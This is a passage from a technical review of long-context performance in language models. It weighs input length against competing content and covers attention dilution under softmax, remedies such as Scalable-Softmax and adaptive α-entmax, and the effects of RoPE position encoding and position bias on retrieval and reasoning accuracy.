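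This comparison is somewhat biased toward attention because the main analysis covers only 512 to 2,048 tokens, which left length little room to explain the losses, while the content ranged from harmless to contradictory. When Liu tested SmolLM2 on up to 8,000 tokens, length explained 18% of the losses. In inputs without contradictions, the losses were much smaller, and attention explained only 2% to 10% of them. Liu acknowledges that these results are correlations. Showing that lost attention causes the errors would require changing the attention weights and checking whether the answers change.

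### What masking measures

Liu also repeated the masking experiment on 1,000 MMLU questions and found that 30,000 masked tokens lowered accuracy by 11 to 18 points on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The loss Du and colleagues reported is therefore real and not specific to one model.

In the retrieval task, though, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost about 46 points of accuracy at 32,000 tokens when Liu masked the neutral filler, and none when the same filler was visible. If the number of tokens caused the loss, hiding them from the model shouldn't reduce accuracy so much more than leaving them visible.

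A likely explanation is that masking leaves gaps in the position numbers, which keep counting through the masked text. In the MMLU replication, Liu deleted the filler and made the position numbers skip ahead, after checking on Llama that this matches ordinary masking. The model's input is then a short text whose position numbers jump from, say, 100 to 30,100.

Ordinary training text has no such jumps, because a token 30,000 positions back always comes with 30,000 tokens in between. The evidence is equally far from the question whether the filler is visible or masked, so distance alone can't explain the 46 points. The difference is that masking leaves the space between them empty. The size of the effect depends on the model and was much smaller on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

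The table above shows signs of the same problem. On GSM8K, Llama lost 19.6 points with masked filler but only 12.3 with visible essays, which is hard to explain if masking removes the distraction and leaves only the length. Du and colleagues connect their results to positional biases from training, so the two papers disagree less about the mechanism than their titles suggest.

The model could see every token in the whitespace experiments, so this objection doesn't apply to them. Liu's results there partly support Du and colleagues. At 4,096 tokens, visible whitespace cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MMLU from 59.1% to 36.0%, so padding can greatly reduce accuracy even if it contains nothing that competes with the evidence.

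But visible neutral text of the same length left accuracy at 57.5%, and masked filler left it at 53.9%. If the token count caused the drop, neutral text should have lowered accuracy as much as whitespace did. Thousands of blank tokens in a row are probably another kind of input that models rarely see in training. The whitespace results then show that *some* long inputs lower accuracy without competing content, which is a weaker claim than that length alone lowers it.

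Liu did not test MMLU with visible neutral filler beyond 4,096 tokens, and looking up a four-digit code requires no reasoning. The largest model has 7 billion parameters and was used only in the masking replication. These experiments give good reason not to use masking to measure the effect of length, but they don't show whether long neutral text harms reasoning.

### Competition without contradiction

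Other experiments from 2026 used competing documents that don't contain a rival answer to the same question. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, kept inputs at 128,000 tokens and varied the share of "hard" passages, which are on the topic of the question but don't contain the answer. The rest was either one repeated filler text or random Wikipedia passages. Accuracy fell steeply as the hard share went from 0 to 10%, and only a little more from there to 100%. In one setting, Qwen2.5-7B suffered 58% of its total loss in that first tenth. (A tenth of 128,000 tokens is still about 100 passages, so this is a rather large drop of ink.)

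In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of distractors at a fixed length on three models. Accuracy dropped most when the distractors had the same format as the evidence. Because length was constant, competing content must have caused the loss.

The study by Gao and colleagues also contains some of the better evidence that length matters. In one experiment, they started with 131,000 tokens, 20% from hard passages and the rest from random ones, and removed only random passages until 27,000 tokens were left. Accuracy rose even though the amount of hard text stayed at about 26,000 tokens. In a second experiment, they started with 80% hard passages and removed only those. Down to 47,000 tokens, the two approaches gave almost identical gains. Below that, removing hard passages worked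 better, because almost no hard passages were left.

Random text therefore seems to lower accuracy when there are already many competing passages. But a random Wikipedia passage may compete a little too, and 131,000 tokens is at the limit of one tested model's window (Llama 3.1 8B) and far beyond the original limit of the other (Qwen2.5-7B).

In a third test, Gao and colleagues shortened the input while keeping the share of hard passages fixed. This doesn't quite isolate the effect of length, although they describe it that way, because cutting the input from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens at a fixed share of 20% also removes about four fifths of the hard passages.

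Results on shorter inputs are similarly mixed. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) gave small models one relevant snippet and 19 others, about 1,500 tokens in total. Phi-2 answered 52.5% of questions exactly right with the relevant snippet alone and 24.5% with 19 hard competitors. Replacing 15 of the competitors with less related snippets of the same length raised accuracy only to 30.5%. The remaining 22-point loss could come from the added length, the four hard competitors that stayed in, or both. If the first few competitors cause most of the loss, as in *The First Drop of Ink*, the swap would understate the effect of competition.

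Recent commercial models show much smaller effects. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, asked 270 questions about long real documents and added either related documents or random ones of matching length:

| Model | Document alone | Four random documents added | Four related documents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3% | 74.8% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.6% |
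| Grok 4.3 | 74.4% | 70.7% | 68.2% |

Related documents lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy significantly more than random ones once Luo and colleagues pooled the results for two and four added documents. There was no clear difference for Gemini. All the drops were a few points and the experiment used 270 questions, so it provides little evidence about whether length or competing content does more damage.

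Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, instead removed filler while keeping all the evidence. One test, BABILong, hides simple facts about people and objects in the text of novels, in inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. Cutting the text to a quarter of its length raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 32.5% to 42.9% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 19.6% to 27.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 gained one or two points, which could easily be due to chance. A quarter of the samples had no filler to remove, so these averages understate the benefit for the rest.

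Removing filler didn't always help. On MRCR, the test with several near-identical requests in a long conversation, Sonnet 4.6 scored 11 points lower after Arjmandi removed only the irrelevant turns.

### Neutral text before a hard problem

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) ran the missing test in *Reasoning Shift*, putting visible neutral text before problems that take a lot of reasoning. The text was 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labeled as old data, and the problems were self-contained. The token positions have no gaps, all the evidence is right next to the question, and nothing in the plays could be mistaken for part of a mathematics problem.

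All five models did worse on 400 olympiad-level problems. The losses ranged from 2.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash, a drop that could be due to chance, to 9.8 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. On graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.3% to 57.6%, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 89.6%. Rodionov and colleagues tested two models with mathematical lemmas and proofs in place of Shakespeare, and both lost about as much accuracy as before.

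The models also reasoned less. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 28,771 reasoning tokens per olympiad problem without the plays and 16,415 with them. On an easier set of problems, the related model Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer only slightly sooner with added text, so it mostly cut the reasoning that came afterwards, when it would normally check its work. Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning from this model, removed the last 64 tokens and let it continue. It stopped within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases without added text and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of added text, although the reasoning so far was identical.

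Less checking probably doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy. When Rodionov and colleagues trained a smaller model on problems with irrelevant text added, its reasoning returned to nearly full length, but its accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 93.8% with 32,000 tokens of filler. Before that training, accuracy had fallen by about three points.

The effect depends on more than the amount of text. A few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and much longer inputs shortened it by about half. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) reports a related pattern in tests with irrelevant prefixes of 1 to 300 tokens, with suppression of the right answer leveling off at about 50 tokens.

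The evidence partly supports both sides of the dispute, depending on the task. When a model only has to look something up, neutral text barely lowers accuracy, and competing text causes most of the loss. When it has to solve a hard problem, neutral text can lower accuracy too, typically by a few points in recent models. Neither result supports the claim that each added token lowers accuracy by a fixed amount.

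### Reciting the evidence before solving

Du and colleagues propose a remedy that makes sense whether length itself or competing content lowers accuracy. The model first copies out the relevant parts of the long input. It then gets a new, short prompt that contains only the copied text and the question.

With 26,250 tokens of essays added to the input as filler, this method raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. Part of that gain is unrelated to length, since the method also raised accuracy without filler, from 70.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4o improved by up to four points on two question-answering tasks from RULER, the harder successor to the needle tests. On the more difficult task, it gained about two points at both 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, whereas one would expect a larger gain at 128,000 if the benefit came mainly from shortening the input.

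This method's success doesn't show whether length or competing text lowers accuracy, because copying out the evidence removes both. The method also depends on complete copying, since the model can't recover any evidence it leaves out. Du and colleagues didn't report RULER results for the small open models because those models' retrieval failures directly lowered their scores.

Removing the long text after the model has reasoned about the problem works less reliably. Rodionov and colleagues prompted models to recheck complete reasoning they had written with Shakespeare's plays in the input. Gemma 4 31B scored 68.3% with the plays still there and 71.8% with them removed, close to the 72.7% it scored without them from the start. Qwen3.5-27B scored only 69.3% with the plays removed, compared with 74.5% when it had never seen them.

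## How softmax spreads attention over more tokens

Softmax gives a simple explanation for why competing text does more harm than neutral text when a model looks up a fact. Each added token takes some attention weight from the others, and it takes more if its score is close to that of the evidence. This loss of weight is called attention dilution, though some papers call it dispersion or fading.

### The lead that evidence needs

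Suppose the evidence scores $g$ higher than each of the other $n-1$ tokens, and those all score the same. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the weights, so we can set the rivals' scores to 0 and the evidence's score to $g$. Each rival then contributes $e^0 = 1$ to the softmax sum, and the weight on the evidence is

$$a^* = \frac{e^g}{e^g + n - 1}$$

For $g = 8$, $e^g$ is about 2,981. Against 999 rivals, the evidence gets 2,981/3,980, or about 75% of the weight. Solving the formula for $g$ gives the lead that keeps the weight at a chosen level $p$:

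$$g = \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Input length (tokens) | Weight on evidence if $g = 8$ | Lead needed for a weight of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 8.0 |
| 32,000 | 0.085 | 11.5 |
| 1 million | 0.003 | 14.9 |

A fixed lead in attention score over the other tokens that works well at 1,000 tokens is nearly useless at a million. But the required lead grows by only 0.69 each time the input length doubles.

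In practice, rival tokens have different scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) treats these scores as random and reaches almost the same rule: the lead over the average rival has to grow like $\ln n$, plus a constant that depends on how much the scores vary. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 2, the constant is 2.

Close rivals do much more damage. If $k$ other tokens score as high as the evidence, its weight can't exceed $1/(k+1)$, even if every other token gets nothing. Three such rivals limit it to 25% in an input of 100 tokens or of a million. Bansal and colleagues extend this to near-ties. If $m$ rivals score at most $\Delta$ below the evidence, then

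$$a^* \leq \frac{1}{1 + m e^{-\Delta}}$$

If the relevant token scores 8 points higher than each neutral token before softmax, about 2,981 neutral tokens together receive as much attention weight as one rival token that matches the relevant token's score. This would explain why tens of thousands of random words can be harmless while a few contradictory statements are not.

*Topology Hub Optimal Transport* (2026) includes a test we can use to check the formula. In one of its models, a softmax gate divides a fixed capacity among the input's tokens. At 128 tokens, the relevant tokens received 99.2% of the capacity. If their scores kept the same lead over those of the other tokens, their share should be about 66% at 8,192 tokens and 6% at 262,144. The measured shares were 67.3% and 6.6%. Accuracy fell from 98.3% at 128 tokens to 84.0% at 8,192 and 3.5% at 262,144.

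A model can still answer correctly when only a small share of its attention goes to the relevant tokens. In another model from the same paper, which passes the input through 16 intermediate vectors, that share fell from 96.2% to 1.4%, but accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 76.3%.

### When dispersion is unavoidable

A model could avoid dilution if it raised the evidence's lead as the input grew. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that a standard transformer can't do this forever. If all scores lie within a range of width $\delta$, however long the input is, then every attention weight satisfies

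$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n} \leq a_j \leq \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

so all the weights shrink towards zero as $n$ grows.

The harder part of the proof shows that such a range exists. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its tokens start from a finite set of vectors. Attention takes weighted averages of vectors, which stay within the region those vectors enclose. The small networks between attention steps are continuous functions, so their outputs also stay within a bounded region. The model's parameters therefore set a limit that the scores can't exceed for any input.

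The theorem doesn't specify the length at which dispersion starts to matter. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread of attention scores in two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In the smaller model, the average spread per head was 5.7, which limits any one token to about 7% of the weight at that length. The widest spread in that model was 14.8, enough to give one token 72% of the weight in a million-token input. The widest spread in the larger model was 32.7, so dispersion would become unavoidable only at around a hundred trillion tokens.

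A trained model can therefore avoid the theorem's effect in practice if its important heads have a wide enough spread of scores. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) similarly notes that its own version of the bound, for scores between $-B$ and $B$, is informative only when the length far exceeds $e^{2B}$. These figures are best cases because they assume that the evidence gets the top score and every other token gets the bottom one.

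Models can also violate the theorem's conditions. If a head attends only to a fixed number of tokens, chosen by proximity or by content, the number of tokens sharing its attention doesn't grow with the input. A position rule that keeps lowering scores with distance removes the lower limit on scores, but it also lowers the scores of relevant tokens that are far away.

Veličković and colleagues studied dispersion by training a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy fell from 98.6% on sets of 16 items to 89.7% on 128, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384. The items had no order, so unfamiliar positions can't explain the decline. But in a larger set, the next-largest items also tend to be closer in value to the largest, which makes the largest harder to identify.

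Making the softmax sharper at test time raised accuracy only a little, from 53.8% to 57.7% for 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% for 16,384. A sharper softmax can't correct a head that gives the wrong item the highest score.

### Multiplying the scores by log n

Since the required lead grows with $\ln n$, an obvious repair is to make all the leads grow at that rate. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies each score by $s \ln n$, where $s$ is a number that each head learns:

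$$a_i = \frac{e^{(s \ln n) z_i}}{\sum_j e^{(s \ln n) z_j}} = \frac{n^{s z_i}}{\sum_j n^{s z_j}}$$

For evidence with a lead of $g$ over equal rivals, the weight becomes approximately

$$a^* \approx \frac{1}{1 + n^{1 - sg}}$$

The weight now rises towards one as the input grows if $g$ is greater than $1/s$, and still falls towards zero if $g$ is smaller. With $s = 0.43$, the cutoff is about 2.3. A lead of 3 gives a weight of 0.88 at 1,000 tokens and 0.98 at a million, while a lead of 2 gives 0.28 and 0.13 at the same lengths. Exact rivals still have equal scores, so the $1/(k+1)$ limit still holds.

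Nakanishi also found evidence that models learn a rule like this without having it built in. In a small language model, each input length up to 1,024 tokens had its own learnable multiplier for the attention scores. After training, the multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve.

A 162-million-parameter model trained with the new softmax on 1,024-token inputs could find a planted seven-digit number in inputs about ten times as long. The same model with ordinary softmax failed on all but short inputs, and at 8,000 tokens none of its heads put much weight on the number. Switching to the new softmax late in training or after it gave only part of the benefit.

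The comparison probably overstates the effect of dilution. Before testing on long inputs, Nakanishi changed a position-encoding setting in both models by a factor of 50 without training them further. This made the ordinary model worse even on short inputs, so some of its failure on long inputs comes from poor tolerance of that change.

### Giving irrelevant tokens no weight at all

Softmax gives every visible token some weight, however low its score. Another repair, α-entmax, replaces it with a function that can give a weight of exactly zero:

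$$a_i = \Big[(\alpha - 1) z_i - \tau\Big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero, and $\tau$ is a threshold chosen so that the weights sum to one. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the function becomes ordinary softmax, and higher values of $\alpha$ set more weights to zero.

With $\alpha = 1.5$, an evidence token that scores at least 2 higher than every other token gets all the weight, whether there are ten other tokens or a million. In general, adding a token with a low enough score leaves the other weights unchanged, which is impossible with softmax.

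However, a head may ignore too many tokens. As an input grows, the gap between the highest scores and the rest tends to widen by chance, so a fixed threshold can cut off tokens that matter. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplies the scores by $\delta + \beta (\ln n)^\gamma$ before applying α-entmax. Here $\delta$ is a constant, and each head computes $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from the current token, so it can sharpen or soften its attention as the input grows.

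They trained 420-million-parameter language models on 2,048-token inputs and gave them two needle tasks from RULER. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Attention function | Easy, 2,000 tokens | Easy, 4,000 | Easy, 8,000 | Easy, 16,000 | Harder, 4,000 | Harder, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.4 | 94.2 | 11.4 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Scalable-Softmax | 99.8 | 99.2 | 92.0 | 75.2 | 64.4 | 14.8 |
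| α-entmax | 99.8 | 89.0 | 21.6 | 1.2 | 64.8 | 7.2 |
| Adaptive α-entmax | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 97.4 | 83.2 | 25.4 |

On the easy task at 16,000 tokens, setting some attention weights to exactly zero hardly helped by itself. Adjusting the attention scores to the input length produced most of the improvement, and combining the two methods helped further. No method performed well on the harder task, even at only four times the training length.

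In smaller models trained on 64-token inputs, the gap appeared only at much longer inputs on a task of matching queries to stored values. Ordinary softmax still scored 97.8% at 64 times the training length and 80.2% at 256 times, but only 3.0% at 1,024 times (about 65,000 tokens). At that length, adaptive α-entmax scored 95.3%, Scalable-Softmax 26.7% and plain α-entmax 9.3%.

Reversing a sequence was much harder. Softmax accuracy fell to 36.0% at 1.5 times the training length and to zero at twice the training length, while adaptive α-entmax scored 96.4% at four times. On sorting, every method scored zero at eight times the training length. All these declines occur beyond the training length, where dilution is only one of several possible causes of error.

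### Searching ten thousand documents

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested dilution in a more demanding setting. They trained BlockSearch, a 600-million-parameter model, to read a collection of documents and a query, then produce the four-digit code of the document that answers the query. The training collections had 256 documents each, and the test collections had 500 to 10,000, or up to about a million tokens.

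The design removes a common confound, unfamiliar positions, however large the collection is. Each document's tokens attend only within that document, position numbers restart with every document, and the query always starts at position 300.

Its accuracy still collapsed. The table gives the percentage of queries from the MS MARCO web-search dataset for which the top answer was right. It includes a dense retriever, which has no softmax over the whole collection because it turns the query and each document into vectors and picks the closest match.

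| Method | 500 documents | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch | 95.8 | 75.2 | 43.8 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| With Scalable-Softmax | 95.5 | 74.5 | 49.8 | 33.8 | 16.5 |
| With document pruning | 96.0 | 74.5 | 50.7 | 38.2 | 18.8 |
| With both | 95.5 | 75.0 | 50.0 | 38.2 | 20.5 |
| Dense retriever | 95.5 | 75.2 | 52.8 | 38.5 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.0 | 72.8 | 52.0 | 35.0 | 16.2 |

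The dense retriever also lost about 75 points, so most of the decline comes from the task, because larger collections contain more documents that resemble the right one. BlockSearch's additional loss of about 20 points still needs explaining. Gemini stays within about four points of the dense retriever throughout, so its results are weak evidence of dilution, although Gollapudi and colleagues cite its fall as a sign that the collapse isn't specific to their model.

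To find the cause, researchers examined the layer where BlockSearch selects the first digit of its answer. They split the attention output into the part from the right document and the part from everything else. The right document's part was 91% as large as the whole output with 500 documents, 19% with 2,500 and 1% with 10,000. The whole output shrank by only 36%, so content from the wrong documents had largely replaced content from the right one.

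*Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues, 2025) proposes another remedy, rescaling the attention output to a standard size to restore a diluted signal. The paper's main task is to name the symbols missing from the input, so every input token matters and dilution mostly makes the output smaller. Rescaling would help less in BlockSearch, because it would amplify the wrong documents along with the right one.

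When the collection grew to 20 times its size, the weight on the right document fell from 0.82 to 0.0018 in the six heads that did most of the retrieval. Gollapudi and colleagues calculate that the document's log-odds (the logarithm of its weight divided by all the other weight) fell by 7.94. Dilution, in the strict sense of more documents sharing the weight, accounts for $\ln 20 = 3.00$ of that fall and would alone have left a weight of about 0.19. The remaining 4.94 came from the document's score falling relative to the others.

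The document's score must fall mainly because the query changes. The document's keys barely depend on the size of the collection, because its tokens attend only to each other. The query, however, already contains information gathered from the whole collection in earlier layers. Dilution in those layers may well have produced a worse query, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Scalable-Softmax raised accuracy on 10,000 documents from 0.2% to 16.5%, although the right document still received only about 2% of the attention weight in those heads. With 5,000 documents, the plain model also gave the right document about 2% and had a similar accuracy of 18.8%. This suggests that accuracy depends on the weight, but that a small weight can be enough.

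Pruning keeps the 256 documents with the highest attention scores at an intermediate layer and hides the rest from later layers. It kept the right document for 96% of queries. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on two documents, pruning raised accuracy with 10,000 documents from 0.5% to 78.5%, compared with 79.5% for the dense retriever. But the training collections also contained 256 documents, so pruning may help partly by giving the later layers the same number of documents as in training.

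A learned constant in the softmax denominator, which lets a head put weight on nothing, barely helped (2.5% on MS MARCO).

### Whether more attention improves the answer

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) report results that seem to contradict the dilution account. They suspected that function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks) carry context forward through a sentence. They added a bonus to the scores of all function tokens before the softmax, in every layer and head, which increased the attention on those tokens by 16% to 24%.

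The extra attention didn't produce better results overall. GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B, an older open model, did slightly better at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and slightly worse at 40 to 90. The 3-billion-parameter Llama got worse, though this result comes from only two runs.

The result is good evidence against the idea that models would predict better if they attended more to function tokens. It also supports Dangal and Shakya's warning against treating a token's average attention as a measure of its importance. But it doesn't refute the claim that losing attention on the evidence causes errors. Attention weights sum to one, so a bonus for every comma and preposition takes weight away from other tokens, which may include the evidence. The experiment also covered distances of only 5 to 100 tokens, and the researchers confirmed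 the increase in attention only at 5 tokens.

They also conclude that the rate at which average attention falls with distance doesn't predict retrieval, but in their main comparison, the model whose attention fell less retrieved better. From a distance of 5 tokens to 80, average attention fell by 90% in the smaller Llama and by 82% in OPT. When the models had to pick out one of four invented names from 80 tokens back, OPT succeeded 84.0% of the time and Llama 58.5%.

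Within each model, the results fit the paper's conclusion. OPT's success rate rose from 36.0% at a distance of 10 tokens to 84.0% at 80 tokens, while its average attention fell. But the four facts were also further apart at longer distances, which may have made them easier to distinguish.

A more relevant intervention would change how the model searches for the evidence. Liu found only a correlation between lost attention and errors, and Bansal and colleagues come closer to testing whether the lost attention causes the errors. Their method reads the input once and stores its keys and values. It then briefly trains the model to predict short stretches of that input, updating only the matrices that produce queries, so the attention scores change while the stored keys and values stay the same.

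Training on the input raised the average results of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by 12.6 points on parts of LongBench v2 and 14.1 points on parts of ZeroScrolls, another collection of long-document tasks. It also did better than using the same computation for longer written reasoning. Bansal and colleagues argue that extra reasoning can't make up for missed evidence, because each new token can take in the evidence only in proportion to the attention weight it places there. The gains fit the dilution account, but training on the input may also help in ways unrelated to that weight.

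## Positions and distances rarely seen in training

The attention score of the evidence depends on its position as well as its content. Models learn to handle the distances between tokens from their training texts, which contain far more short distances than long ones. Some of the accuracy lost on long inputs may therefore come from distances that were rare in training, in addition to any dilution of attention.

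### How transformers represent word order

Attention by itself compares only content, so if every token could attend to every other token, shuffling the input would not change any token's output. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a position vector, made of sines and cosines of the token's position, to each token's vector. Some later models learned a separate vector for each position, so they had no vector for positions beyond the last one in training.

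Most open models now use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RoFormer*. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. For pair $i$ of a token at position $p$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x'_{2i} \\ x'_{2i+1} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos p\theta_i & -\sin p\theta_i \\ \sin p\theta_i & \cos p\theta_i \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_{2i} \\ x_{2i+1} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \theta_i = b^{-2i/d}$$

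Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key and $b$ is a constant called the base, often 10,000. When a query meets a key $m$ tokens earlier, only the difference between their angles matters, so the pair adds

$$A_i \cos(m\theta_i + \varphi_i)$$

to the score. The content of the two tokens sets $A_i$ and $\varphi_i$, and the distance $m$ does the rest.

A head with $d = 128$ entries has 64 pairs. With a base of $b = 10{,}000$, pair $i$ needs $2\pi b^{2i/d}$ tokens for a full turn, which is about 6.3 tokens for the fastest pair and about 54,400 for the slowest. In a model trained on inputs of 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair turns by only 27 degrees during training, and 18 of the 64 pairs never complete a turn. If the same model is then given 32,768 tokens, the slowest pair turns by up to 217 degrees. Its cosine, which stayed between 0.89 and 1 in training, now falls as low as −1, and the model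 has not been trained to handle such values.

Training at 32,768 tokens would fix most of this, but not all. *Beyond Real* (2025) points out that a pair of dimensions must make a full turn in training to cover every value of both its sine and its cosine. At 32,768 tokens, the slowest pair turns only 217 degrees, so its sine never goes below −0.6.

### Rare distances within the training length

A sequence of $L$ tokens contains $L - m$ pairs of tokens at distance $m$, so in a sequence of 2,048 tokens, distance 1 occurs 2,047 times and distance 2,047 occurs once. Even if every text filled the training length, only about a quarter of the pairs would be at least half that length apart. Shorter texts make long distances even rarer. In *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted distances in SlimPajama, a public training collection, cut into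 sequences of at most 2,048 tokens. Distances of 1,024 or more made up less than 20% of the total, and those of 1,536 or more less than 5%.

A model can therefore be used to inputs of a certain length and still have had little training on the longest distances in them.

To test whether rarity matters, An and colleagues trained two 1.3-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on sequences of 2,048 tokens and one on 4,096. During training, they measured the longest input in which each model could still find at least two of four hidden numbers. The 4,096-token model reached 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the 2,048-token model needed about a trillion. But when each model first reached 1,280 tokens, that distance had occurred about 100 billion times in its training. The number of training examples at a distance seems to predict success better than the length of the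 training sequences does, although this comparison covers only two models.

Their remedy, STRING, provides better evidence because it changes only the distances that RoPE uses and needs no training. In a nine-token input, the distances from the last token to each token, including itself, are normally 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. STRING drops the three largest and reuses smaller ones, giving 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 0. It then adds a small constant to the shifted distances so that the true neighbors remain the closest tokens. With An and colleagues' settings, STRING treats a token 100,000 positions back in a 128,000-token input as if it were about 57,000 back.

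| Test | Model | Ordinary RoPE | With STRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four needles, at training length | Average of seven models | 67.8 | 85.7 |
| RULER, 128,000 tokens | Llama 3.1 8B | 77.0 | 80.0 |
| RULER, 128,000 tokens | Llama 3.1 70B | 66.6 | 81.7 |
| RULER, 128,000 tokens | Qwen2 72B | 53.7 | 84.6 |
| InfiniteBench (nine long tasks) | Llama 3.1 70B | 45.3 | 56.9 |

These gains show that the encoding of long distances caused many of the retrieval failures in these models. They don't prove that rarity in training was the reason, because the same change would also fix any other problem with large distances. About 70% of the improvement on InfiniteBench came from one task, looking up the value stored under a key, where the score rose from 2.2 to 76.1. The English question answering score rose only from 13.7 to 16.7. Accuracy still fell with length, from 87.2 on RULER at 100,000 tokens to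 81.7 at 128,000 for Llama 3.1 70B with STRING.

*LaMPE* (2025) also remaps distances without training, but adjusts the mapping to the length of the input. *Shuffle the Context* (2026) perturbs the position numbers during training so that the model depends less on exact positions. This improved Llama 3 8B's RULER results at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. Gains were smaller for Qwen3 4B, which was already close to the maximum score on several tasks.

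### The beginning, the middle and the end

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) popularized the finding that models do well with evidence at either end of the input and worst with evidence in between. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 points when the document containing the answer was in the middle. Rare distances alone don't explain this pattern, because they would make models do worst with evidence at the beginning, which is furthest from a question at the end.

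One explanation starts with the causal mask, the rule that hides later tokens. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) works out what the mask does when every token spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can see. With one layer, all tokens influence the last one equally. With two, the last token averages over vectors that are themselves averages of everything before them, and the earliest tokens are in nearly all of those averages. If $x$ is a token's position as a fraction of the input, its influence after $H$ layers is

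$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

where 1 is the average. With two layers, a token 1% of the way in has an influence of 4.6 and a token in the middle has 0.69. A third layer changes these to 10.6 and 0.24.

The formula leaves out residual connections, which carry each token's own vector past the attention step. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that stacking layers shifts influence towards the beginning of the input, while stronger residual connections shift it towards the end. Together, these effects can give tokens at both ends more influence before any training. But trained heads don't spread their attention evenly, so the theory can't be used to predict how strong the effect will be in a real model.

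Training data also affects which positions a model uses well. A later paper with the same main title, *Lost in the Middle* (2025), found that training on tasks that require recall over long stretches produces a bias toward the beginning of the input, training on tasks about recent items produces one toward the end, and training on both produces the familiar U-shape. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) reported that training Mistral 7B on questions whose answers could be anywhere in 4,000 to 32,000 tokens largely removed the loss in the middle. The architecture may well create the initial bias, but training can evidently undo most of it.

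The U-shape also depends on how full the context window is. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens on short true-or-false problems surrounded by filler. The U-shape held until the input filled about half of the window. Beyond that, accuracy for evidence at the beginning fell to or below the accuracy for evidence in the middle, while accuracy for evidence at the end held up. This result and An and colleagues' finding that most failures on needle tests in 13 open models occurred in the first third of the input both fit the account based on rare distances.

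The evidence's position seems to affect mainly whether a model finds it. Veseli and colleagues paired each reasoning problem with a question about a fact stated in the text. On problems where a model got the stated fact right, it solved 72% to 82%, depending on the model, and the evidence's position made much less difference. Where it got the fact wrong, it solved 35% to 52%, roughly what guessing would achieve.

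The effect looks small in the newest models, at least on short inputs. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the document containing the answer between five positions among 20 documents. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Some of each gap is probably noise, since chance alone would make the five scores differ. DeepSeek-V4's gap was larger in Arabic, at 6.2 points. Step-by-step reasoning made the tested DeepSeek models' scores more even across positions.

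Twenty documents fill only a small part of a modern context window, though, and the other 19 were random, so they were unlikely to be confused with the right one. Chroma's 2025 needle test used longer inputs and also found no notable effect of position. I would not extend either result to difficult questions in a nearly full window.

### Stretching the position encoding

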